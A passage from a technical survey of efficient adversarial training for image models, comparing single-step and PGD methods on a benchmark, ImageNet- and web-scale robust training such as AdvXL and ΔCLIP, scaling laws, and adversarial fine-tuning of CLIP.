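The benchmark fixes the number of epochs, but an epoch is ambiguous for free training, which repeats each minibatch m times, and Pan and Yao don't state m. Free training took about as long as the methods that make two passes per minibatch, so it must have received roughly 200 epoch-equivalents. The network therefore went through the dataset about 25 times if m was 8, as in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, or about 100 times if m was 2. The low clean accuracy suggests a larger m, because Free-2 gave high clean accuracy and little robustness in 2019, though averaging and label smoothing make that comparison less certain.

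In the study by Jia and colleagues, Free-8 took 4.2 times as long to train as FGSM-RS. That ratio fits 110 full epochs with eight passes per minibatch, or 880 epoch-equivalents, four times as many as FGSM-RS received. The original method avoids this increase by dividing the number of epochs by the number of passes per minibatch. On the short schedule, Free-8 took 58 minutes instead of 215 and lost only 0.9 points under AutoAttack. Free training looks about as fast as FGSM-RS in one study and far slower in the other, mainly because the researchers counted its epochs differently.

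### Do single-step methods match PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Their CIFAR-10 results support this when PGD is trained without weight averaging. Fourteen of the 19 fast methods had higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD's 44.33%, and free training was level with PGD. But weight averaging raised PGD's accuracy to 50.49%, which none of the 19 reached. NuAT came closest, 0.4 points lower, and took 42% as long to train.

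The fair comparison depends on whether the fast methods also used weight averaging. *FastAT Benchmark* states that every method did, but it also includes a version of PGD without it. The memory figures suggest that this version was the only exception. PGD training used 1.30 GB without averaging and 1.39 GB with it. Plain FGSM, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM also used 1.39 GB, although without a stored average they should need no more memory than PGD without one. The same difference of 0.08 or 0.09 GB appears on the other two datasets. Pan's later work on weight drift also credits the weight average with rescuing the benchmark's plain FGSM result.

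The appropriate baseline is PGD with averaging. In the benchmark, the best single-step methods come within about half a point of it on CIFAR-10 but don't match it.

The result also depends on the attack. Under PGD-50, LIET had 55.97% robust accuracy and FGSM-PGI had 55.82%, both ahead of averaged PGD at 54.17%. Under AutoAttack, averaged PGD beat both. FGSM-LAW's lead over PGD had also shrunk under AutoAttack. Comparisons using only PGD attacks therefore tend to favour these single-step methods, perhaps because penalising changes in the network's outputs makes gradients less useful to the attacker.

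PGD without averaging is also a surprisingly weak baseline here. Jia and colleagues measured 48.93% for it on the same type of network, 4.6 points more than Pan and Yao, and 46.83% even in a short run of about 30 epochs. The benchmark's long cyclic schedule lowers the learning rate gradually, which probably gives the network more time to overfit. Choosing the best checkpoint can't fully fix this, because the learning rate was still too high for good accuracy at the earlier checkpoints. The benchmark's PGD network may also have trained on a shorter attack. Its training took 3.7 times as long as FGSM-RS, close to the ratio of 4 expected for seven steps, while ten steps would give 5.5.

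Weight averaging raised PGD's accuracy by 6.2 points in the benchmark, but raised FGSM-PGI's by only 0.08 points when Jia and colleagues tested the last checkpoint. Overfitting helps explain the difference, since averaging helps most when the final weights have overfitted, and FGSM-PGI's accuracy had not declined by the end of their runs.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The harder datasets separate the methods more clearly. The time and memory figures below are for Tiny-ImageNet:

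| Training | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 21.76% | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 GB |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 GB |
| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 GB |
| GradAlign | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 GB |
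| PGD | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 | 4.47 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 GB |

LIET is the only fast method in the benchmark that beat averaged PGD on any dataset under AutoAttack. It led by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, less than the standard deviation of 0.16 for averaged PGD, so the two are effectively level. Because LIET took only 40% as long as averaged PGD, this is the strongest result for single-step training in the benchmark.

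NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, only N-FGSM with AAER did worse than NuAT. GAT and FGSM-PCO also dropped sharply, to about 11% on Tiny-ImageNet, while N-FGSM and LIET declined less. Someone who chose a method from the CIFAR-10 results alone could therefore easily choose a poor one for another dataset, although Pan and Yao write that the rankings are broadly preserved across datasets.

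Some methods that otherwise look efficient use too much memory to be practical. FGSM-PGI stores perturbations for every training image, so it used 2.54 GB on CIFAR-10 but 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, about four times as much as N-FGSM. The version of ConvergeSmooth that starts from stored perturbations needed 21.21 GB. LIET was slightly more robust than FGSM-PGI on all three datasets and used hardly more memory than FGSM-RS.

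#### Variation between seeds

With three runs per method, one collapsed run can sharply lower the average. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its accuracy under PGD-50 averaged 47.19% with a much smaller spread, so the collapsed run probably still looked fairly robust under PGD. FGSM-RS's result of 43.09% ± 5.33 would fit two runs at about 46% and one at 37%.

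The benchmark also hides many collapses, because it evaluates averaged weights from the best checkpoint. Pan searched the released training logs for collapsed runs, which he defined as those where validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell by more than 30 points in one epoch, then stayed below 10% for three epochs while accuracy under FGSM remained above 30%. He found 11 on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100. In all nine CIFAR-100 runs, the averaged weights collapsed too, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights never collapsed. A low standard deviation in the benchmark therefore shows that averaging and checkpoint selection produced a consistent result, but the training itself may still have been unstable.

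### What remains unequal at 100 epochs

The benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs, so averaged PGD uses 2.7 times as much GPU time as LIET on CIFAR-10. PGD could complete about 37 epochs in the 2,605 seconds that LIET takes, but nobody has reported that run under the benchmark's settings. When Jia and colleagues shortened PGD training from 110 epochs to about 30, its AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.1 points. If averaged PGD lost as much, it would be about 1.6 points behind LIET. The actual loss could be smaller, because shorter runs also leave less time for overfitting.

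Another way to match training time is to train the single-step method for longer. N-FGSM could train for about 360 epochs in the time that averaged PGD takes for 100. This might not improve it, since FGSM-RS collapsed when Jia and colleagues trained it for longer. The extra time might be more useful for training a wider network, which raised the accuracy of several of their single-step methods under AutoAttack by one to three points.

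Pan's guarded method, which combines two output penalties with resets to the average, provides the best evidence so far that single-step training can match a strong PGD baseline. It takes about half as long as PGD and came within 0.04 points of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, 0.25 points ahead, but Pan chose the penalty weights after comparing AutoAttack results for about ten combinations. An earlier combination averaged 26.10%, below PGD. The results for the other methods were taken from the published benchmark, without a similar search.

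The Tiny-ImageNet result is more convincing. With little tuning on that dataset, the method reached a mean of 20.47% over three seeds, 0.7 points above averaged PGD, and the runs differed by only about 0.2 points. The guard never reset the weights in these runs, so the gain came from the penalties. No PGD network in this comparison used the same penalties, although TRADES had already combined a penalty on output differences with a multi-step attack.

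## Cheap attacks in ImageNet-scale and web-scale robust training (2020–2026)

Researchers working on CIFAR-10 usually judge faster methods against seven- or ten-step PGD. ImageNet researchers mostly stopped using attacks of that length around 2020. Xie, Wu and colleagues used 30 steps in 2018, but in 2020 Xie and a different team trained robust networks with a single step. Since then, the strongest ImageNet networks have used one to three attack steps, usually at a perturbation budget of 4/255, along with newer architectures, longer training and more data.

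### One attack step and smoother activations

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs using FGSM-RS, with one attack step of 4/255, equal to the perturbation budget, from a random start. Training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. The factor is probably below two, despite two gradient passes per minibatch, because the attack pass can skip the weight gradients.

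They blamed part of the network's weakness on ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit's input crosses zero. A small perturbation can therefore change the gradient abruptly. They replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as SILU, defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and Parametric Softplus, (1/α)·log(1 + e^(αx)) with α = 10. They also tried keeping ReLU in the forward pass and using Softplus's slope only in the backward pass, which let them test the attack and the weight update separately:

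| Change to the ReLU network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth slope in the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope in the weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth slope in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SILU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| ReLU with a second attack step | 68.7% | 33.6% |
| ReLU with 200 epochs | 71.4% | 31.2% |

Switching to SILU gained 9.3 points, compared with 0.6 from a second attack step. SILU's smooth gradient helped more in the weight update than in the attack, so much of the benefit probably comes from easier optimisation rather than stronger training examples.

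The same recipe worked on much larger networks. EfficientNet-L1, from a family of convolutional networks designed partly by automated search, reached 58.6% robust accuracy and 82.2% clean accuracy. Ordinary training gave it 84.1% clean accuracy, only 1.9 points higher. The robust accuracy figure comes from PGD-200 and would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, SILU made a ResNet-18 less robust and raised its training error, while Softplus improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points. SILU's failure seems to depend on the set-up, because the record CIFAR-10 networks described below also use it.

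### One, two or three steps

Salman and colleagues released robust ImageNet networks in 2020 to study whether robust networks transfer better to other tasks. They trained the networks for 100 epochs with three-step attacks. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained with one-step attacks for 110 epochs. Their recipe combines light data augmentation, strong weight decay and a perturbation budget that grows gradually at the start of training. They applied it to XCiT, a variant of the vision transformer, and to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers.

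In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained with two steps of the adaptive PGD attack that AutoAttack also uses. They started from normally trained networks and added heavy augmentation, which mixes and distorts the training images. They also used a ConvStem, a few overlapping convolutions, in place of the layer that cuts an image into separate patches.

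Their small ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem had 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained from random weights. Starting from a normally trained network instead added 4.6 points, heavy augmentation added another 5.3, and extending training from 50 to 300 epochs added a further 2.0. The number of attack steps mattered less. After 50 epochs, one-step training reached 46.4% and two-step training 47.5%. After 300 epochs, a third step raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.2%.

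On this network, however, the extra steps gained more for the computation they added than the longer schedule did. The second step increased computation by half and gained 1.1 points, while the longer schedule multiplied computation by six and gained 2.0. On the larger ConvNeXt-B, a third step gained only 0.14 points, or seven of the 5,000 test images. These results fit Singh and colleagues' recommendation of two steps as a compromise, although each comparison is based on single runs.

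### AdvXL: small images first

AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduces the cost of each gradient pass as well as their number. Training has two main stages:

1. Pretrain for a long time on small images with a weak attack. By default, images are 112 × 112 pixels and the attack is PGD-1 with a step of 4/255.
2. Fine-tune briefly on 224 × 224 images with PGD-3.

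A vision transformer's patches have a fixed size, so halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter as many patches and roughly a quarter of the computation. Removing 75% of the patches from full-size images saves as much computation but works less well. In tests with ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, pretraining on full-size images gave 54.5% accuracy under PGD-20, and pretraining on smaller images gave 52.5%. Removing patches gave 49.3% when the remaining patches formed one block and 46.5% when they were scattered at random.

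The researchers also varied the attack in each stage while keeping the other stage at its default:

| Attack steps | Pretraining: clean | Pretraining: PGD-20 | Fine-tuning: clean | Fine-tuning: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 72.1% | 52.6% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Stronger attacks in pretraining made almost no difference to final robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy. In fine-tuning, a second attack step added 1.7 points and a third only 0.2. Fine-tuning was essential, since the network had only 39.3% robust accuracy after pretraining on small images. Using the same extra computation for more pretraining was much less effective.

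#### Training on captions

Web images rarely have class labels, but many have captions. AdvXL uses these with help from CLIP, a type of model with an image encoder and a text encoder that learn to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. AdvXL keeps an already trained text encoder fixed and trains only the image encoder. If hᵢ is the vector for image i, tⱼ the vector for caption j, and τ a learned scale, half of the loss is

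$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The other half matches each caption to the images in the same way. The attack changes the images to raise this loss, so the image encoder has to match perturbed images with the right captions.

More varied data improved robustness even without more training. A ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone had 54.7% accuracy under PGD-20. Using ImageNet-21K, a larger set of about 13 million images, raised this to 56.1% with the same number of training samples. Tripling the samples in pretraining gave 58.3%, and 2.56 billion samples from LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images, gave 62.2%. All four runs used PGD-1 in pretraining. In the ViT-B/16 tests, adding attack steps in pretraining had gained at most 0.1 points, so extra data was a much better use of computation.

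#### How much computation AdvXL saves

Epoch-equivalents need an adjustment when image size changes. Let one epoch-equivalent be a gradient pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 pixels. A stage that trains on n images of width r with K attack steps then takes approximately

$$\frac{n}{1.28\text{ million}}\,(K+1)\left(\frac{r}{224}\right)^2$$

epoch-equivalents. For the default ImageNet run, pretraining on 256 million samples takes 100 and fine-tuning on 38.4 million takes 120, for a total of 220. Training on all these samples at full size with PGD-3 would take 920, about 4.2 times as many.

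The largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights. Its pretraining used DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, and two attack steps instead of one:

| Stage | Samples | Image width | Attack steps | Epoch-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.12 billion | 84 | 2 | 1,688 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.4 million | 224 | 3 | 120 |
| Final fine-tuning | 6.4 million | 336 | 3 | 45 |

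The total is about 1,850 epoch-equivalents. Applying PGD-3 to 5.12 billion full-size images would take 16,000 at a width of 224, or 8.6 times as many. Wang, Li and colleagues claim a saving of about 20 times, which matches the calculation only if "full size" means a width of 336. Most of the saving comes from the smaller images, which reduce the compute for each pretraining pass by a factor of about seven. Using two attack steps instead of three saves only a quarter of the passes.

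### Attack steps and compute compared

All of these networks have published AutoAttack results at 4/255. The table includes the previous record holder, a large Swin transformer that Liu and colleagues trained in 2023. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations and follows the convention in the AdvXL paper, which counts each gradient pass as one forward pass. The compute figures exclude any ordinary training done beforehand.

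| Network | Training data | Attack steps | Epoch-equivalents | Compute | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | ImageNet | 3 | 400 | 0.21 | 33.2% |
| WRN-50-2 (Salman) | ImageNet | 3 | 400 | 0.58 | 38.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T (Debenedetti) | ImageNet | 1 | 220 | 0.13 | 44.4% |
| XCiT-L12 (Debenedetti) | ImageNet | 1 | 220 | 0.54 | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem (Singh) | ImageNet | 3 | 1,200 | 0.71 | 50.2% |
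| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem (Singh) | ImageNet | 2 | 750 | 1.5 | 56.1% |
| Swin-L (Liu) | ImageNet | 3 | 1,200 | 5.3 | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | DataComp-1B and ImageNet | 2, then 3 | 1,850 | 39.6 | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | DataComp-1B and ImageNet | 2, then 3 | 1,850 | 63.4 | 71.0% |

The number of attack steps predicts robustness poorly here. Debenedetti and colleagues' one-step ConvNeXt-T beat the three-step WRN-50-2 by 6.3 points with less than a quarter of the compute, probably because of its newer architecture and training recipe. But every network above 50% used at least two steps at some point in training.

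AdvXL's largest network scored 11.4 points higher than the Swin-L, using about 12 times the compute. It also had a thousand times as many training images available and five times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the two-stage method. Image size may account for a point or two. In the AdvXL paper's comparison, testing on images 320 pixels wide instead of 224 raised a ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem from 57.7% to 59.4%.

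### Adversarial training of CLIP from scratch

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, extended this approach to CLIP itself. Their model, ΔCLIP, classifies images by comparing them with written class names, so it needs no training on ImageNet labels. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and then trained the image encoder against attacks, using DataComp-1B with a mixture of original and machine-written captions:

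| Stage | Samples | Image width | Attack steps | Budget | Epoch-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.12 billion | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 3,000 |
| Second | 512 million | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 1,600 |
| Third | 128 million | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 1,125 |

Training totaled about 5,700 epoch-equivalents, three times AdvXL's total, and took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. ΔCLIP reached 74.8% on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% at 4/255. The robustness test used two of the attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images, so the result isn't directly comparable with the table above. The best of the fine-tuned CLIP models tested reached 42.5%, but those models had far less adversarial training and a smaller image encoder.

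The gain varied greatly between datasets. On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP had a robust accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for the next-best model. On satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset, it had 5.0%, lower than all but one of the fine-tuned models. Training on web-scale data therefore doesn't ensure robustness on every kind of image.

The researchers also used ΔCLIP as the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then trained the whole system on images perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. Training with PGD-5 at 8/255 raised accuracy on a question-answering test from 41.1% to 52.4% under attacks of that size, but reduced clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training failed completely when they started from ordinary CLIP, so this stage seems to need a robust image encoder.

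### Single-step training without collapse

Several large single-step runs avoided catastrophic overfitting at a perturbation size of 4/255. Debenedetti and colleagues trained networks with up to 104 million weights, and AdvXL's ViT-B/16 had 50.6% robust accuracy with one attack step in both training stages. Training a ReLU ResNet-50 with single-step attacks for 200 epochs reduced its robust accuracy only slightly. Xie, Tan and colleagues still used early stopping in their 200-epoch EfficientNet runs to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

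None of these results is for a larger perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-RS network lost its robustness at 6/255 on ImageNet, though plain FGSM did not collapse there. ΔCLIP used four attack steps when its budget rose to 8/255, so it doesn't show whether fewer steps, including a single step, would have worked at that budget.

Training at 4/255 can give considerable robustness at 8/255. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with two-step attacks at 4/255, and it kept 30.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 28.7% for an XCiT-L12 that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-B for 25 epochs at 8/255, it reached 33.2%, but clean accuracy fell by about four points. A researcher who needs robustness at 8/255 can therefore do most of the training at 4/255, where short attacks are more reliable.

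### Ten attack steps and synthetic data

The strongest CIFAR-10 networks still used multi-step attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on hundreds of millions of mostly generated images, using ten-step PGD at 8/255, the TRADES loss and weight averaging. They estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record.

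They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of training data. One version is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training samples, and A, α and β are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The training runs took about 7,822·N·D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6·N·D for language models. Convolutional networks use each weight at many positions in an image, and the attack repeats the whole calculation.

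Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute C gives the best division between network size and data:

$$N^*\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With good generated images, the exponents were about 0.48 and 0.52, so when the compute doubles, the network and the dataset should each grow by about 40%. With the poorest images, another version of the fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the compute should go to network size.

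The laws showed that the previous record network was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the record. A network half the optimal size should need only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and it takes less compute to run.

#### Attack steps in the scaling laws

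Every run used ten attack steps, so we can't use the scaling laws to work out how much compute should go to the attack. Two-step training would need three gradient passes per minibatch instead of eleven, if we ignore the extra work for TRADES. With the same compute, the network and the dataset could then each be about 1.9 times as large. But a weaker attack could change the fitted constants, including the loss that scaling can't remove. Fitting the same law to two-step runs would show which effect is larger.

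AdvXL's results favour shorter attacks, but at a perturbation budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, several studies found that two-step training scored four to five points lower than seven- or ten-step training. Bartoldson and colleagues' choice of ten steps may therefore be reasonable for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though it would probably waste compute on ImageNet at 4/255.

#### The limit of scaling

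The laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. To find out why accuracy levels off, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. They also gave the images to GPT-4. The researchers judged 727 images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image seemed to show something else.

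If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. This estimate is rough because the participants were few and belonged to the research team. But it suggests that at 8/255, some attacks on robust networks change what a small image appears to show, so no training method should be expected to reach 100%.

Generated images have so far helped less on ImageNet. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) say earlier attempts brought limited improvements. They found that the training loss could oscillate and lead to overfitting, and proposed ways to reduce the problem. The CIFAR-10 scaling laws may therefore not hold on ImageNet, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests with vision transformers on that dataset.

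## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained vision and vision-language models (2019–2026)

Most of the methods so far save computation by shortening the attack. Adversarial fine-tuning can save it by shortening the training, because it starts from pretrained weights. Two epochs of fine-tuning with a ten-step attack take 2 × (10 + 1) = 22 epoch-equivalents, while 90 epochs of single-step FGSM-RS training from random weights take 90 × 2 = 180. If the network must first be pretrained for 90 ordinary epochs, the fine-tuning total is still only 112.

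This comparison assumes that the network and dataset are the same and that two epochs are enough. The number of epochs needed depends on how robust the starting network is and how much the new task differs from the old one.

### Image classifiers

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, it reached 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training from scratch gave 45.8% and 24.3%, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

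Part of this lead probably comes from a weak baseline. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch had 100% robust accuracy on their training images, a clear sign of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues later reached 56.8% with early-stopped PGD training on CIFAR-10, though in a different set-up. The five-epoch figure also excludes the adversarial pretraining, which used a dataset 25 times the size of CIFAR-10. That extra computation makes sense only if many tasks share the pretrained network.

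The robust features carried over to new classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from pretraining, robust accuracy fell by only about one point in a test on a smaller network. Training only the last layer on CIFAR-10 still gave 46.6%. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which combined adversarial pretraining with tasks that need no labels, also reports that robust pretraining speeds up later fine-tuning, but most of the final robustness came from the adversarial fine-tuning.

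#### Starting from an ordinary network

Hendrycks and colleagues got little robustness when they pretrained without an attack. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) had more success in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, where they adversarially fine-tuned normally trained networks for ten epochs. Their learning rate starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The low start is meant to keep the network from forgetting clean images, and the quick fall leaves it less time to overfit. In their tests, keeping the rate constant for longer raised robust accuracy on training images but lowered it on test images.

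Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 486 minutes and reached 51.7% accuracy under PGD-20. Training with the PGD-7 method of Mądry and colleagues took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%. Jeddi and colleagues therefore claim a speedup of about ten times, but the 486 minutes can't include the 200 epochs of ordinary training that come first, which they put at about 750 minutes for the same network on CIFAR-100. The two stages together would take longer than free training, which took 785 minutes. In the same table, ATTA started from random weights and reached 51.0% in 134 minutes.

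For ImageNet, they give these figures for a ResNet-50 at 2/255:

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 |
| Free | 64.5% | 43.5% | 52 |
| FGSM-RS | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 |
| Fine-tuning from a stronger network | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 |

Fine-tuning was slower than FGSM-RS and no more robust, but its clean accuracy was 8.5 points higher. Starting from a stronger network with the same architecture, pretrained on about a billion weakly labelled or unlabelled images, added 7.5 points of robust accuracy and 5.0 points of clean accuracy without lengthening the adversarial stage. Adversarial training on that many images would have taken far more compute, so the main advantage of fine-tuning here may be access to such networks rather than a shorter run.

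### Moving a robust network to a new task

A robust network can lose its robustness when it learns a new task from clean images. The loss doesn't penalize losing robust features, so the network can pick up others that an attacker can easily erase. The new classification layer may make this worse because it starts with random weights, and its first gradients can disturb the robust features. Freezing the features protects them but prevents them from adapting to the new images.

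*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) reports that early work tried to preserve robustness without attacks during fine-tuning, but later studies found that attacks were needed for high robustness on the new task. Among the refinements it describes, RoLI gives the classification layer a robust starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. TWINS uses two copies of the network and keeps the batch-normalization statistics from pretraining in one of them.

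AutoLoRa separates the two goals with a low-rank adapter. Such an adapter leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix W, the matrices B and A of a rank-8 adapter together contain 16,384 numbers, compared with about a million in W. AutoLoRa trains the adapter branch on clean images and the main network on perturbed ones, which keeps the two objectives from making conflicting updates to the same weights.

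#### Why adapters save little time

Adapters and similar methods reduce the number of weights to train, and with it the memory for their updates, but the attack still has to send gradients through the whole network to the pixels. Zhao and Bagchi measured this with Swin-B, a vision transformer, on Caltech256, a dataset of photographs. Each run lasted 40 epochs:

| Weights trained | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD-7 |
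|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.3 hours | 3.8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Classification layer only | 0.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 12.0 hours |

Training only the last layer cut training time by 11% with PGD-7 and by 40% with single-step FGSM, because the FGSM attack took up a smaller share of the total. Shortening the attack therefore saves more time than freezing the network, and doing both saves the most.

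### Catastrophic overfitting during fine-tuning

Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a robust Swin-B with plain FGSM, without a random start. They saw no catastrophic overfitting at 4/255 or 8/255. Across their datasets, FGSM fine-tuning was on average 0.39 points less robust than PGD-7 fine-tuning at 4/255 and 1.39 points less robust at 8/255. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images and took about a quarter of the time.

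Training the whole network brought the problem back at larger budgets. On Caltech256, signs of it appeared at 12/255, and at 16/255 FGSM fell 10.0 points behind PGD-7. These comparisons use each run's peak robustness, so they don't show how much robustness remained at the end of training. FGSM was more stable when fewer weights were trained, up to 12/255 with adapters (here, small extra layers) and up to 16/255 when only the bias terms changed. Training only the classification layer never led to collapse, even at 32/255.

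At 8/255, training fewer weights also gave better networks. These are the FGSM results on Caltech256:

| Weights trained | Clean | Under PGD-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 77.87% | 50.13% | 231 |
| Classification layer only | 86.74% | 52.21% | 139 |
| Biases | 84.81% | 55.50% | 199 |
| Adapters | 86.92% | 56.86% | 198 |

Adding a random start or GradAlign changed average robust accuracy by less than half a point, and GradAlign took 51% longer. Defences against catastrophic overfitting seem unnecessary in this setting.

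Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting the trainable weights limits how far the features can change, and so keeps the network away from the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described. This fits the results for the classification layer, since if the features stay fixed, the loss can't become much more curved around the images. But FGSM still isn't a good attack at every budget. At 32/255, the FGSM-trained layer had not collapsed, but it was about half as robust as the PGD-trained one.

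The comparison with training from scratch is less controlled. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness, but it differed from the Swin-B in architecture as well as starting point. The Swin-B also started out robust, so its results don't show whether FGSM would be stable on a pretrained network with no robustness.

### TeCoA and the text encoder

CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, is such a network. The original version learned from 400 million pairs. To classify an image x, it compares the image vector φ(x) with a text vector ψ(t) for each class, computed from a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". The score for class k is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

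$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big)$$

CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. Small adversarial perturbations can make it fail. ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, averaged 73.1% accuracy on 13 datasets without perturbations, but 0.0% with perturbations of size 2/255.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, set out to make CLIP robust on classes that do not appear in the fine-tuning data. Ordinary adversarial training of the image encoder can make it robust on one dataset, but the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that it breaks the match between images and text on which zero-shot classification depends. Their method, TeCoA, keeps the text vectors in the loss:

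$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

PGD raises this loss by moving the image vector away from the text vector of its true class, and the weight update moves the image vector back. This is the usual min-max training, with fixed text vectors in place of a classification layer. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

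The original TeCoA recipe fine-tuned for ten epochs with two attack steps and a budget of 1/255, which takes 30 epoch-equivalents. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead used two epochs with ten steps, or 22 epoch-equivalents, and compared the two recipes on the smaller ViT-B/32, both at 1/255. On ImageNet, the new recipe raised TeCoA's robust accuracy from 35.8% to 53.2%. On the zero-shot datasets, robust accuracy was 38.2% with both recipes, and clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.1%.

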